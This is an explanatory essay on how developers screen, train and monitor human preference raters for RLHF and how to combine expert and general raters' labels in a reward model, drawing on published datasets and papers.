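For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic recruited raters mainly on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, from US workers with the platform's "master" qualification. The workers chatted with a model, chose between two replies at each turn, and largely decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The researchers read samples of the most prolific workers' conversations and kept workers whose writing was sophisticated and varied; they did not filter on agreement. They conjectured that good writers would also be good judges, and hoped that varied data from a crowd would be as good value for money as a smaller, more carefully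 checked dataset.

| | OpenAI, InstructGPT | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Agreement with researchers, graded writing | Spot-checks of writing |
| Meaning of "helpful" | Detailed written instructions | Largely the workers' own intuition |
| Reported agreement | 72.6% between raters | About 63% between raters and researchers |

The two agreement rates measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that screening worked. However, Bai and colleagues considered their figure poor compared with similar projects. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), for example, raters agreed with researchers on 77 per cent of one set of summaries, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73 per cent.

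OpenAI's data also give reason to doubt that screening raises agreement. The company hired a second group from the same suppliers without a screening test, and these raters agreed with each other 77.3 per cent of the time, more than the screened group. This was not an experiment on screening, however, and the two groups may have judged different answers. The screened raters did have preferences in common. When OpenAI divided them into five groups and trained reward models on the labels from four, the models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for raters whose labels were used in training.

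Anthropic's researchers found that roughly 20 workers had supplied about 80 per cent of their data, a narrower pool than the word "crowd" suggests. A developer who wants a crowd's variety has to cap the number of labels from each person.

### The entrance test

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, gives two standard criteria for screening candidates: how often they agree with each other and how often they agree with experts. *Llama 2* (2023) describes Meta's four tests. The first was a 50-minute test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing, with a pass mark of 90 per cent on the first part. The second had 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking and writing, and candidates had to match Meta's criteria on 80 per cent of the answers. The third had 31 questions about the quality of answers, and in the fourth, candidates wrote responses to at least six of 18 prompts. *PLLuM*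 (2025), on a family of Polish language models, describes a recruitment task close to the real work, in which candidates rated answers on five-point scales and wrote a better answer when the model's was inadequate.

Suppliers of experts often test skills other than rating. Bianet describes video interviews in which an AI avatar assesses technical depth but also counts "ums" and measures pacing. Mercor says it accepts only 1 to 2 per cent of applicants. However selective the process, a candidate who speaks fluently about pharmacology may not notice a missing warning in a written answer. A buyer should therefore test the supplier's recruits itself, using sample pairs.

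Short tests often pass or fail the wrong candidates. Suppose a test has 40 questions and a pass mark of 32, or 80 per cent. A candidate who would agree with the developer on 85 per cent of questions in the long run fails about 14 per cent of the time, and one who would agree on 75 per cent passes about 30 per cent of the time. Giving borderline candidates a second set of questions takes less testing time than lengthening the test for everyone.

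The pass mark also has to suit the questions. If a developer's researchers agree with each other on only 73 per cent of ordinary pairs, a pass mark of 80 per cent on such pairs requires candidates to agree with the researchers more often than the researchers agree with each other. The test should therefore use pairs on which several staff members or experts independently chose the same answer.

### A guide that settles hard cases

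A definition of "helpful" does little to guide raters when the more helpful answer is less truthful. For InstructGPT's final evaluations, OpenAI instructed raters to prefer the more truthful and harmless answer in most cases. They were to choose the more helpful answer only if it was much more helpful, was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and did not concern a high-stakes subject such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

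The rule favours the cautious answer to the ibuprofen question. The friendlier answer omits a risk to the kidneys, and its tone cannot make up for that on a medical subject. A worked case in the guide should give this reasoning as well as the verdict, because raters will have to apply the reasoning to other drugs. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early project, sent Scale AI about 100 example comparisons along with its instructions.

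Worked examples can also mislead raters. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite research on "instruction bias", in which the dataset creator's instructions influence annotators and can make a model look better than it is. If every example favors the longer answer, raters may conclude that the developer wants long answers. The guide should include some examples in which the shorter answer is better and some in which a confident answer is the worse one.

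Asking separate questions can also make the task clearer. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who judged helpfulness and safety separately agreed with each other on 69.00 per cent of pairs for helpfulness and 66.53 per cent for safety, compared with 61.65 per cent for those who gave one overall preference. Agreement with the researchers also rose. This is better evidence for splitting judgements than the comparison of AI-labelled datasets by Ivison and colleagues, because people gave the labels. However, it shows that the separate questions were easier to answer consistently, not that the answers were correct.

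### The practice round

*Thomson* (2026), which includes advice on working with expert annotators, recommends checking a draft guide against a checklist before any annotator sees it. Annotators then label independently before any discussion, and after the full round they reconcile only selected disagreements. If they talked first, they might agree only because one of them was persuasive.

In a practice round, each rater can label perhaps 40 pairs alone and write a one-line reason for each choice. The developer then reads the reasons where raters disagreed. If two raters read an instruction differently, the developer rewrites it. If one of them overlooked a warning, the developer points it out. If both understood the task and simply prefer different answers, the developer should let the disagreement stand. The raters then label new pairs, since repeating the old ones would mostly test their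 memory.

Some suppliers pay raters for their training time. A writer for The Spinoff who joined an "advanced generalists program" in 2025 had to verify their identity, watch an onboarding video and join a paid training programme, with long documents on how to rate answers.

### Gold items, feedback and removal

Once the real work begins, the developer mixes in gold items that look like any other pair. If a rater gets one wrong, the developer should discuss the answer with them. In *Eye of Judgement* (2025), a project on evaluating Russian-language models, supervisors in each field set an examination before the main work. When an annotator's score differed from the reference answer, the supervisor read the annotator's comments to see how serious the difference was. This catches careless annotators and can also catch faulty reference answers, which are a real possibility when the annotator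 is an expert.

Scores on gold items are as noisy as entrance test scores. A developer might check each rater on batches of 40 gold items and flag anyone with 11 or more errors.

| Rater's long-run accuracy on gold items | Flagged after one batch | Flagged in two batches running |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 69% | 48% |
| 0.50 (guessing) | 99.9% | 99.8% |

In a pool of 200 good raters, a single batch of gold items would flag about six by chance, so it is safer to give feedback after one bad batch and remove a rater only after two. But if one item in twenty is a gold item, a rater labels 800 items before completing a batch, and someone who is guessing could submit many bad labels before anyone noticed. The developer can use more gold items in a rater's first week and fewer later. It should also retire gold items once it has explained their answers, because raters remember the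 answers and may share them.

Removing every rater with a low agreement score may help little. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that excluding workers with lower agreement rates did not help, but taking the majority label of three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. Removal makes most sense for people who are guessing or cheating. Lodoen and Orchard describe a project that used agreement scores to assign work to a "super group" of raters who agreed closely with experts.

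Raters need to be able to give feedback as well as receive it. OpenAI answered raters' questions in a shared chat room. Anthropic invited its selected workers to a Slack channel, and when they pointed out that some models replied more slowly, it raised their pay for the extra time. The communications specialist who spoke to Bianet had team leaders who rarely answered questions about shifting guidelines, and some of them posted "No DMs!" on their profiles. Her colleagues worried that one poorly rated task would end their contracts. Raters in that position have good reason to guess what an instruction means rather than admit that they don't know.

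### When to retrain, and what to do with old labels

Raters need retraining as soon as their instructions change. OpenAI revised its instructions throughout the InstructGPT project. At first it asked raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but it dropped the question because it made raters speculate about how someone would use the answer. It replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether an answer denigrated a protected class. Raters can also need training before they work on a new subject. The PLLuM project sent all prompts on controversial or toxic topics to annotators affiliated with NASK, a Polish research institute, who had received additional training in ethics and safety auditing.

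Raters' work changes more gradually as models improve. Bai and colleagues found that their preference model predicted raters' choices less accurately when both answers had high scores. They suggest that good answers may be harder to tell apart, but also note that their data contained fewer of them. Agreement can therefore fall as models improve, even if raters judge as well as before.

When agreement between raters falls, a developer can look for the cause with anchor pairs, a fixed set of pairs from the start of the project that each rater sees only once. If agreement falls on new pairs but holds steady on anchor pairs, the new pairs are harder, and raters may need more time or expertise. If agreement falls on both, the raters' standards have probably drifted apart, and the developer should hold a recalibration round.

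Retraining works like the practice round, but with recent pairs. Raters label the same set alone, and the developer compares their choices by kind of prompt and brings the pairs they disagreed on to a meeting. Whoever is responsible for the guide decides each case that should have one answer and adds it to the guide as a worked example. The raters then label a fresh set. If agreement does not recover, the guide may still be unclear, or the question may have no single answer.

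Labels made under an old guide are not necessarily wrong, but they may reflect different priorities from the new one. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness first when labeling InstructGPT's training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. This change matters only for pairs in which the more helpful answer is less truthful or more harmful. If such pairs are uncommon in its data, a developer can relabel only those and keep the rest of its old labels.

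To check whether relabelling is necessary, the developer can draw 400 old pairs at random before retraining anyone. Raters judge half of them again under the old guide and half under the new one. The first half provides a baseline, because people often contradict their own earlier choices. Suppose 25 per cent of labels change under the old guide. If 28 per cent change under the new one, the difference is well within the margin of error of about nine points, and the old labels can stay. If 45 per cent change, the developer should relabel the affected kinds of prompt or leave them out of training. It can make this decision later only if it stores the guide version with every label.

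### How far training can take a general rater

Experiments that train general raters and then compare them with domain experts on the same preference pairs are hard to find. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports an encouraging result: raters agreed with researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. But the researchers were not specialists in the subjects of the texts, and raters could check each summary against its source, so the same may not hold for questions about drug interactions.

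Training raters also has limits when the task depends on interpretation. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) studied evaluative language, the words writers use to express attitudes. Agreement was too low to rely on either human or AI labels for training a classifier. The paper cites earlier work in which annotators agreed least about attitudes that a writer only implies.

Anthropic told its raters that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only honest answers, yet they often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. Training could probably fix this where the instruction did not, since anyone can learn to click on every link. Raters could also learn to check that an answer about a child's dose gives the syrup's strength. But training cannot teach them to notice omissions that nobody thought to put in the guide, which a pharmacist learns to spot through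 years of practice. To find out how far training has helped, a developer should therefore repeat the trial against experts, using new pairs that involve facts the training did not cover.

### When agreement is the wrong goal

The main objection to this training is that it can remove the differences between raters for which the developer hired a broad pool. *AAPOR short course 2026*, teaching material that applies survey error theory to data labelling, distinguishes the influence of individual annotators on the labels from the problem of missing annotators. Training and filtering for agreement can reduce individual influence while making the problem of missing annotators worse.

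A screening test can do this even if nobody intends it. Suppose 60 per cent of applicants belong to a group that agrees with the developer's staff on 80 per cent of questions, and 40 per cent to a group that agrees on 70 per cent. On the 40-question test with a pass mark of 32, about 59 per cent of the first group and 11 per cent of the second would pass. The second group would then make up only 11 per cent of the rater pool, or 20 per cent if the pass mark were 30. For InstructGPT, OpenAI sought raters who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, but selected them partly for agreement with its researchers.

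This hardly matters for a paracetamol dose, because if one group of raters more often misses a wrong dose, the developer wants fewer of them judging doses. It matters when the labels are supposed to represent a population, which is the case where Coyne considers agreement checks inappropriate. It also matters for judgements such as whether a remark is hateful, which Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) describe as highly sensitive to annotators' beliefs and demographics.

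The developer can still train such a pool in the procedure, including reading both answers to the end, using the scale correctly and saying when they have no preference. Gold items, such as a sensible answer paired with one written for a different prompt, can test attention without testing taste. Repeating questions, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, will help catch people who answer at random.

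### Signs of trouble

Rushed work is visible in the time log. At 250 words a minute, two answers of 300 words take about two and a half minutes to read, so a rater who regularly decides in 40 seconds has not read them. Other signs are a strong preference for the answer on the left and reasons that would fit any pair. Raters may rush because of the terms of their work. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* relays a Bloomberg report that contractors, some earning as little as $14 an hour, reviewed answers from Google's chatbot Bard "at breakneck speeds". On the project Bianet described, contractors lost their pay for any task that ran over the time limit. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very high-quality work on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour, although workers on Mechanical Turk produced data much faster.

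Raters who ask a chatbot which answer is better are harder to detect, and reliable figures on how many do so are hard to find. Close agreement with a particular chatbot is weak evidence of copying, because both may be right. A better test uses gold items that the chatbot gets wrong. A rater who repeats the chatbot's mistakes on these but does well on other gold items is probably copying. Copying does the most harm when the rater is a domain expert, because the developer pays an expert's rate for an AI label and then counts it as independent confirmation of other AI labels. The developer can also measure how much a chatbot's suggestions affect honest raters. *The LLM Effect* (2024) had experts assign topics to documents with and without a language model's suggestions, and compared their agreement with the model in each setting.

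A developer's guidelines can require raters to judge answers outside their expertise. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported on internal guidance for contractors who evaluated Google's Gemini models through GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi. Earlier guidelines had told them to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, such as coding or mathematics. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, the new ones read: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Contractors were to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the subject. They could skip a task only if much of the information was missing or if harmful content required a special consent form. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* gives the example of a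 niche cardiology question, which a contractor with no scientific background could previously have skipped.

Both articles rely on TechCrunch's reporting, but Google did not dispute the wording in its reply to Engadget. Google said that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help measure how well its systems work. The case is therefore evidence about how Google evaluated Gemini, and does not show that uninformed ratings trained a reward model.

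Google's defence is reasonable if raters score format separately and their notes stay attached to the scores, but not if they have to give one overall verdict. Suppose a rater guesses on the 30 per cent of prompts outside their field and has an accuracy of 0.85 on the rest, for an overall accuracy of 0.745. By the formula for the worth of a label, 100 such labels are worth about 24 perfect ones. If the rater skips the unfamiliar prompts, the remaining 70 labels are worth about 34, so the developer learns more. One contractor quoted by Engadget made the same point, objecting that skipping was meant to make ratings more accurate by passing the task to a better-qualified person.

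When experts ignore the guide, their errors on gold items usually cluster around one criterion, or their scores barely vary, like the strictest psychiatrist's scores for boundaries in Jafari and colleagues' study. The developer should ask for the reason before removing anyone. If a pharmacist keeps rejecting answers for outdated dosing advice and the guide calls those answers acceptable, the guide is wrong. But if the pharmacist rejects them for being too chatty, and the developer has decided that the tone is right, the pharmacist should follow the guide or judge only the dose.

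## Combining both groups' labels in one reward model

A pharmacist who knows about doses and a general rater who knows what reads well may compare the same two answers. If the developer puts all their choices into one dataset without recording who made them, training treats every label alike. If the groups disagree, the answer with the higher score then depends on how many labels the developer bought from each group.

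### Plain pooling

Suppose a user has missed a tablet and asks whether to take two next time. Answer A is cheerful and says yes. Answer B says that doubling up is unsafe with many medicines and tells the user to check the leaflet. In this invented example, general raters prefer A 60 per cent of the time and experts prefer it 5 per cent of the time. If experts supply a fraction *s* of the labels, the fraction that favours A is 0.60 − 0.55*s*. This drops to one half when *s* is about 0.18, so the reward model scores A higher if experts supply less than about 18 per cent of the labels, and B higher if they supply more.

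| Expert share | Labels favouring A | Score gap in favour of A | Factor on the odds of A, at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.41 | 58 |
| 10% | 54.5% | 0.18 | 6 |
| 20% | 49% | −0.04 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 32.5% | −0.73 | 0.0007 |

If experts supply 10 per cent of the labels, the developer pays for their expertise but still trains the policy to recommend the double dose. At 20 per cent, the reward model scores the two answers almost equally, although experts find the question easy. The experts' labels alone would give a reward gap of −2.94.

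The experts' influence on how the reward model judges a prompt depends on their share of the labels on similar prompts. A project can get 20 per cent of all its labels from experts and have almost none on missed doses, because most of its experts are programmers. The pooled dataset doesn't reveal the problem, since a 54.5 per cent split looks like an ordinary close call between two decent answers.

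### The Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell studied this problem in 2023. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the training data, such as a rater's expertise. They show that a reward model trained on such data ranks answers by the Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is its average share of the vote against each of the other answers.

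With two answers, the Borda winner is the one that most labels favour. Adding a third answer can change the order. Suppose answer C also advises against the double dose, but curtly and without giving a reason. Sixty of every 100 raters rank the answers A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A.

| | Share against A | Share against B | Share against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
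| Answer B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Answer C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Answer B has the highest Borda count, although 60 raters in 100 prefer A to B. The reward model has only one score for each answer, so it cannot match all three splits at once. Its average loss is lowest when each answer's predicted total wins equal its total wins in the data, so an answer with more total wins gets a higher score. Here B scores about 0.3 above A. The ranking follows the Borda count exactly if raters compare every pair of answers equally often and the reward model can give each answer any score.

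Adding the extra answer happened to favour the sound advice here, but it could as easily have counted against it. The developer chooses which answers raters compare, and when groups of raters disagree, that choice can determine which group's preferred answer ranks first.

### Routing by topic

Assigning each topic to only one of the groups avoids mixing their labels within a topic. If only pharmacists label questions about medicines, the expert share on those questions is 100 per cent and the gap is −2.94, however many general raters label recipes and travel plans.

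In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) tested a version of this on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. Four programs acted as raters, each reliable in one region of the task and closer to guessing elsewhere. The trained walker averaged 259 points when a randomly chosen rater answered each query and 890 when the rater most expert on it answered. The score for balancing rose from 396 to 756, though results varied widely over the five runs. Daniels-Koch and Freedman assumed that the developer knows how expert each rater is on every query, which they say is not feasible with real people. Developers have to estimate real raters' expertise from credentials and trials on sample pairs.

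Some comparisons fell outside every simulated rater's area. The same happens when a user asks how a medical condition affects their tax, since neither a doctor nor an accountant can judge the whole answer. The developer can have each judge a part, but this is slower and costs twice as much.

Routing also depends on sorting prompts correctly. If a classifier sends 10 per cent of the medicine questions to general raters, the gap for the missed dose shrinks from −2.94 to −2.14, which still favours the right answer. A harder problem is that one reward model learns from every topic, so if general raters prefer long answers to thousands of travel questions, the model may favour long answers about medicines too, especially where there are few labels from pharmacists.

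A cheaper plan is to ask an expert only when general raters disagree, but this misses the errors they share. Three general raters would agree unanimously on 28 per cent of pairs like the missed-dose one, so no expert would review those pairs, even though 77 per cent of the unanimous verdicts would favour the double dose.

### Weighting the labels

If both groups have already labelled the same kind of prompt, the developer can count each expert label several times. For answer B to win, each expert label has to count more than twice if experts supply 10 per cent of the labels, and more than 22 times if they supply 1 per cent. Weights that large magnify individual mistakes. If 10 of 1,000 labels come from experts and each counts 22 times, the result is about as noisy as one from 250 labels of equal weight.

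Giving a pharmacist's labels extra weight across the whole dataset also gives them extra influence over jokes and cover letters, so the weight should vary by topic. Developers can weight demographic groups the same way, but the right weights then depend on whose preferences the model should reflect.

When several people label the same pair and it has a correct answer, their votes can be weighted by their label accuracies. If raters err independently, the best weight for a rater with accuracy *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). An expert with an accuracy of 0.90 gets a weight of 2.20, and a general rater with an accuracy of 0.70 gets 0.85. Two general raters have a combined weight of 1.69 and can no longer outvote the expert, but three have 2.54 and can, even if they share a misconception.

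Another option is to train one reward model for each group and average their scores, which gives a different result from pooling the labels. With equal weights, the score gap for the missed dose is (0.41 − 2.94)/2, or −1.27, compared with −0.73 for a pool that is half expert. Answer B scores higher once the experts' model has more than 12 per cent of the weight. Averaging favours a nearly unanimous group because the score gap grows increasingly fast as a split approaches 100 to 0. This helps when the group is right about a medicine, but it does harm if its members merely share a fashionable preference.

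### Estimating each rater's reliability

Accuracies are expensive to measure on every topic, so several methods try to infer them during training. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, treat each label as a mixture of informed judgement and guessing. For a question with K possible labels, the probability that a rater gives a particular label is

*e* × (the model's probability for that label) + (1 − *e*)/K

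where *e* is the rater's expertise, from 0 for pure guessing to 1. Training adjusts the model and every rater's *e* together, without any correct answers. A rater whose labels fit the pattern in everyone's data gets a higher *e*, and one whose labels look random gets a lower one. Suppose there are two possible labels and the model currently gives a rater's choice a probability of only 0.1. If the rater's *e* is 0.9, the label pushes the model about 30 times as hard as it would if *e* were 0.1.

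Ghiasvand and colleagues tested this on real crowd labels for four text-classification tasks, such as deciding whether a Wikipedia comment is a personal attack. They built the training pools from the workers who agreed most and least with the reference labels, so the pools were much more uneven than a typical crowd. REALM beat the best alternative by an average of 2.9 points on the three tasks where workers' quality varied. With one label per comment, it raised a mid-sized model's accuracy on personal attacks from 84.7 to 92.4 per cent. REALM made almost no difference on the fourth task, where trained raters had similar quality.

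These were classification tasks, not preference pairs. The method is less dependable on preference pairs because a rater's expertise is hard to estimate when there are only two possible labels. In one simulated two-option task, a rater who was right 90 per cent of the time got an *e* between 0.28 and 0.44. Ghiasvand and colleagues also let expertise vary by task, the feature most relevant to a pool of specialists, but they tested that version only on three simulated raters.

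Raters' accuracy can also be estimated from how often they agree with each other. As in the pilot with both groups, two raters who err independently agree at a rate that depends on both their accuracies. Three raters give three such rates, which is enough to work out each rater's accuracy. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) uses this principle to weight each rater's vote. Its tests used simulated raters and, again, control tasks. In crowds of 7 to 15 raters with error rates mostly between 15 and 40 per cent, the weighted vote beat a plain majority about 90 per cent of the time, usually by less than four points. The method needs every rater to label every pair, which would be very expensive with experts.

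Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, drop the need for shared pairs. They insert a trust value *t* for each rater into the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*t*(r_A − r_B)))

A positive *t* means the rater's choices follow the scores, a value near zero means they are random, and a negative value means the rater consistently picks the lower-scoring answer. When *t* is negative, the method reverses the rater's labels and learns from them, which works for a saboteur or someone who has misread the scale.

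Reversing every score and every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the labels alone cannot show which side is right. The method starts all raters with equal trust and so in effect follows the majority. In tests with simulated raters, it found the right direction in all 200 runs when three raters were reliable and one always favoured the worse option, and the wrong direction in all 200 when one was reliable and three were opposed. Hosseini and colleagues also used only simulated raters, on artificial scores and control tasks.

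### When a minority looks like an error

Experts are often a minority in the pool, and on the missed-dose question they also consistently disagree with the majority. If a developer applied the trust formula to such pairs alone, with an expert share of 10 per cent, the pooled labels would slightly favour A, the double dose, and training would start in that direction. It would then fit both groups by giving general raters a small positive trust value and experts a negative one. The score gap would settle at +2.94 in favour of the double dose, compared with +0.18 under plain pooling. Above an expert share of 18 per cent, the gap would settle at −2.94 instead, so the method turns a narrow lead for either answer into a large one.

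REALM cannot reverse a label, but it could treat the experts as guessers. Estimating one trust value for each person across all topics would reduce this risk, since experts and general raters agree on most ordinary questions. However, a single value cannot show that a pharmacist is reliable on medicines and average on tax. It is safer to estimate reliability by topic from gold items, whose answers are set outside the rater pool. On gold items about missed doses, the experts in this example would be right 95 per cent of the time and general raters 40 per cent. One rater's score on a batch of gold items is noisy, so the developer can use the group's average until it has more data on each person.

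Gold items don't help when the minority has different tastes. Chhan and colleagues simulated a crowd of 15 in which 11 people wanted a one-legged robot to run forward and 4 wanted it to jump high. The raters' weights separated the two groups early in training, but not once the robot could do both. They call a minority that consistently differs a "cartel", a term that originally meant people trying to push the result away from the truth. The mathematics is the same for saboteurs, people with an unpopular goal and the only two pharmacists in a pool of twenty, so a developer who finds such a cluster should find out who is in it before changing anyone's weight. This requires a dataset that keeps an identifier for each rater. Chhan and colleagues say public preference datasets typically don't include both rater identifiers and several people's labels on the same item.

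### Separate scores and expert labels last

A reward model can also score each answer separately on each dimension. Experts' labels would train the correctness score, and general raters' labels would train the appeal score. For the missed dose, the gaps are −2.94 for correctness and +0.41 for appeal. With equal weights they add up to −2.54, so B wins with a probability of 93 per cent. The number of expert labels then affects the correctness score's precision but not its influence. As with the paracetamol answers, a threshold on correctness is safer than a sum, though training may still lead the policy to wrong answers that the correctness score fails to catch.

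In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) learn the components during training instead. Their reward model has four scoring parts and a router that sets how much each one counts for a given behaviour. They trained it on real people's preferences, but for simulated locomotion, mazes and robot arms. With labels from 100 annotators, it averaged 84.3 on the locomotion tasks, compared with 77.4 for the same model with a single part. With the same number of pairs labelled by 10 annotators, the two were nearly equal. This is some evidence that a varied pool is harder to represent with a single score. However, the router uses only the behaviour, not the rater's identity, so the model would still average the judgements of an expert and a general rater who disagree about the same pair.

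The last option is to train on general labels first and finish on expert labels. This suits a developer with many cheap labels and a few thousand expensive ones, because the reward model can learn about tone and clarity before expert labels correct it on substance. The length of the final stage implicitly sets how much the expert labels count. On the missed-dose question, this stage moves the gap from 0.41 towards −2.94, and stopping early leaves it in between. If the final stage runs too long, the reward model may memorise a small expert dataset or lose what it learned about other topics. Mixing in some general labels from other topics reduces that risk. The developer should choose the stopping point using pairs that neither stage trained on, including both medical and ordinary prompts.

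For most teams, routing is the place to start because it is easy to explain and check. Teams can then use weights from gold items to combine labels on topics that both groups have labelled. Methods that infer rater reliability without correct answers are better used to flag raters for review than to change labels automatically.

### HelpSteer3-Preference

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) has the largest public example of a rater pool with both general raters and specialists. More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions labeled its 40,476 preference pairs.

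| Subset | Pairs | Extra entry requirement | Supplier | Source of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | None | Scale AI | WildChat |
| Science and mathematics (STEM) | 4,918 | Degree in a relevant subject | Scale AI | WildChat |
| Code | 8,857 | Work experience in software engineering | Scale AI | ShareGPT |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Fluency in the language | Translated | ShareGPT |

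WildChat and ShareGPT are collections of real conversations with chatbots. Seventeen language models wrote the answers. Three to five annotators independently judged each pair of answers on a six-level scale, from the first being much better to the second being much better, and explained their judgment in one or two sentences. They could search the internet but not use AI tools.

Wang and colleagues then dropped any pair for which even one annotator had called both answers invalid. For each remaining pair, they kept the three labels that agreed most and discarded the pair if those still differed by more than two points. The average of the three, rounded to a whole number, became the final label. Pairs that averaged out to a tie stayed in the published dataset but were left out of the training data.

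After this filtering, agreement was very high, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 (weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones). Keeping only the three closest labels guarantees much of this agreement. Even if five people chose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three would always agree. The filter is reasonable for removing careless labels, but in a pool of one pharmacist and four general raters, it would often remove the pharmacist's label.

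The researchers trained reward models on different combinations of subsets, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. They tested each model on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two sets of answer pairs in which one answer is right or acceptable and the other is not. The figures are the percentages of pairs in which the model gave the better answer the higher score.

| Labels used for training | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
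|---|---|---|
| General only | 77.1 | 69.7 |
| STEM only | 78.4 | 68.9 |
| Code only | 73.5 | 72.0 |
| Multilingual only | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| General, STEM and Code | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| All four | 78.5 | 68.9 |

Adding specialists' labels to the general ones raised both scores, but it also increased the number of pairs by 74 per cent and brought in new kinds of prompt. The gains may therefore not come from mixing the two groups of raters. The four-point gain on JudgeBench could also be partly chance. The reported percentages fit a test of 350 pairs, so the gain amounts to 14 more correct choices.

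The code specialists' results show how much the instructions matter. Their labels gave no visible advantage in their own field. On JudgeBench's coding questions, the model trained only on their labels chose correctly 54.8 per cent of the time, compared with 59.5 per cent for the model trained on general raters' labels and 66.7 per cent for the one trained on STEM labels. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 42 pairs, which would make the gap between code specialists and general raters two pairs.

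Wang and colleagues suggest that the labels and the tests measured different things. They had told the programmers to consider whether code had enough comments and followed an established style, as well as whether it worked. The tests check only whether it works, and RM-Bench's correct solutions often lack comments. The detailed results support this explanation. The code-only model chose correctly in 94.0 per cent of RM-Bench pairs where the better answer was also longer or better formatted, but in only 52.2 per cent of pairs where the worse answer was, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The programmers may have applied their guidelines well. A developer who wants working code should use automated tests to check that it works and programmers' labels to judge readability.

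Adding the multilingual labels to the three English subsets lowered both scores. The model trained on the English subsets alone scored a short correct answer above a short wrong one 84.6 per cent of the time, but above a long wrong one only 59.8 per cent of the time. For the multilingual model, the figure fell only from 84.7 to 78.3 per cent. Wang and colleagues think such differences in the effect of length may explain why the combination did worse than its parts.

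The multilingual subset differs from the rest in its supplier, its languages and often the age and difficulty of its prompts, so we can't conclude that fluent speakers are better raters than scientists or programmers. Translated's annotators gave hedged judgements more often than Scale AI's, which Wang and colleagues suggest could reflect either the suppliers' training or easier prompts. The general and STEM subsets make the fairest comparison because they share a supplier and a source of prompts. The STEM model did about as well as the general model with roughly a quarter as many pairs. But the two groups labelled different questions, so the reason could be harder or more informative prompts rather than better raters.

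A reward model's place in the table also did not predict how much it improved a policy in training. When Wang and colleagues trained a policy with the English reward model, the policy's score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, rose from 62.4 to 87.0. With the multilingual reward model, which had ranked first on RM-Bench, the score rose only to 69.8.

They also trained reward models that write a critique before giving a score. One trained on all four subsets scored 82.7 on RM-Bench and 75.1 on JudgeBench, well above the 78.5 and 68.9 in the table. It started from a different language model, so the comparison is not exact, but conflicting labels may do less damage when the reward model can infer what each prompt requires. Each score takes more than 100 times as much computation, so these models are impractical for most policy training.

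A developer could isolate the effect of the raters by having both groups label the same pairs under the same guide and training one reward model on each set of labels. HelpSteer3-Preference does not do this, so it cannot show how much of any difference comes from expertise.

### AI labels guided by a small human set

AI judges are a third source of labels. They are cheap enough to label millions of pairs, but they need human examples of good judgements. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs from public datasets and used AI judges with human guidance to select 26 million for training.

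People first verified a small set of "gold" pairs. They had to check facts with a search engine and could ask AI assistants for help, but remained responsible for the final choice. The researchers trained a reward model on pairs labelled by AI judges and tested it against the gold set. For each gold pair the model got wrong, the software retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unverified data. For each pair it got right, the software retrieved fewer as the model's confidence rose, with four at 60 per cent confidence and one at 90 per cent. AI judges then labelled the new pairs, with similar gold examples in their instructions, and each label combined several models' verdicts. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

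Human checking accounted for most of the improvement in the first round. Selecting pairs with AI judges alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while selecting them with human annotators raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI judges similar gold examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with using AI judges without them. This was less effective than human checking but can be applied to far more pairs.

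A further experiment kept the same annotators but varied the information and tools they had. The starting reward model scored 71.0. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised this to 71.4. With AI-written notes on what a good answer to that prompt should contain, the score reached 72.1, and with search engines and AI assistants as well, it reached 74.2. The annotators judged different pairs in each condition, but the researchers had checked beforehand that the three sets gave similar results. Better tools can therefore improve labels from the same annotators, which makes them worth trying before replacing general raters with specialists. However, because the annotators had AI help, the gain does not reflect human judgement alone.

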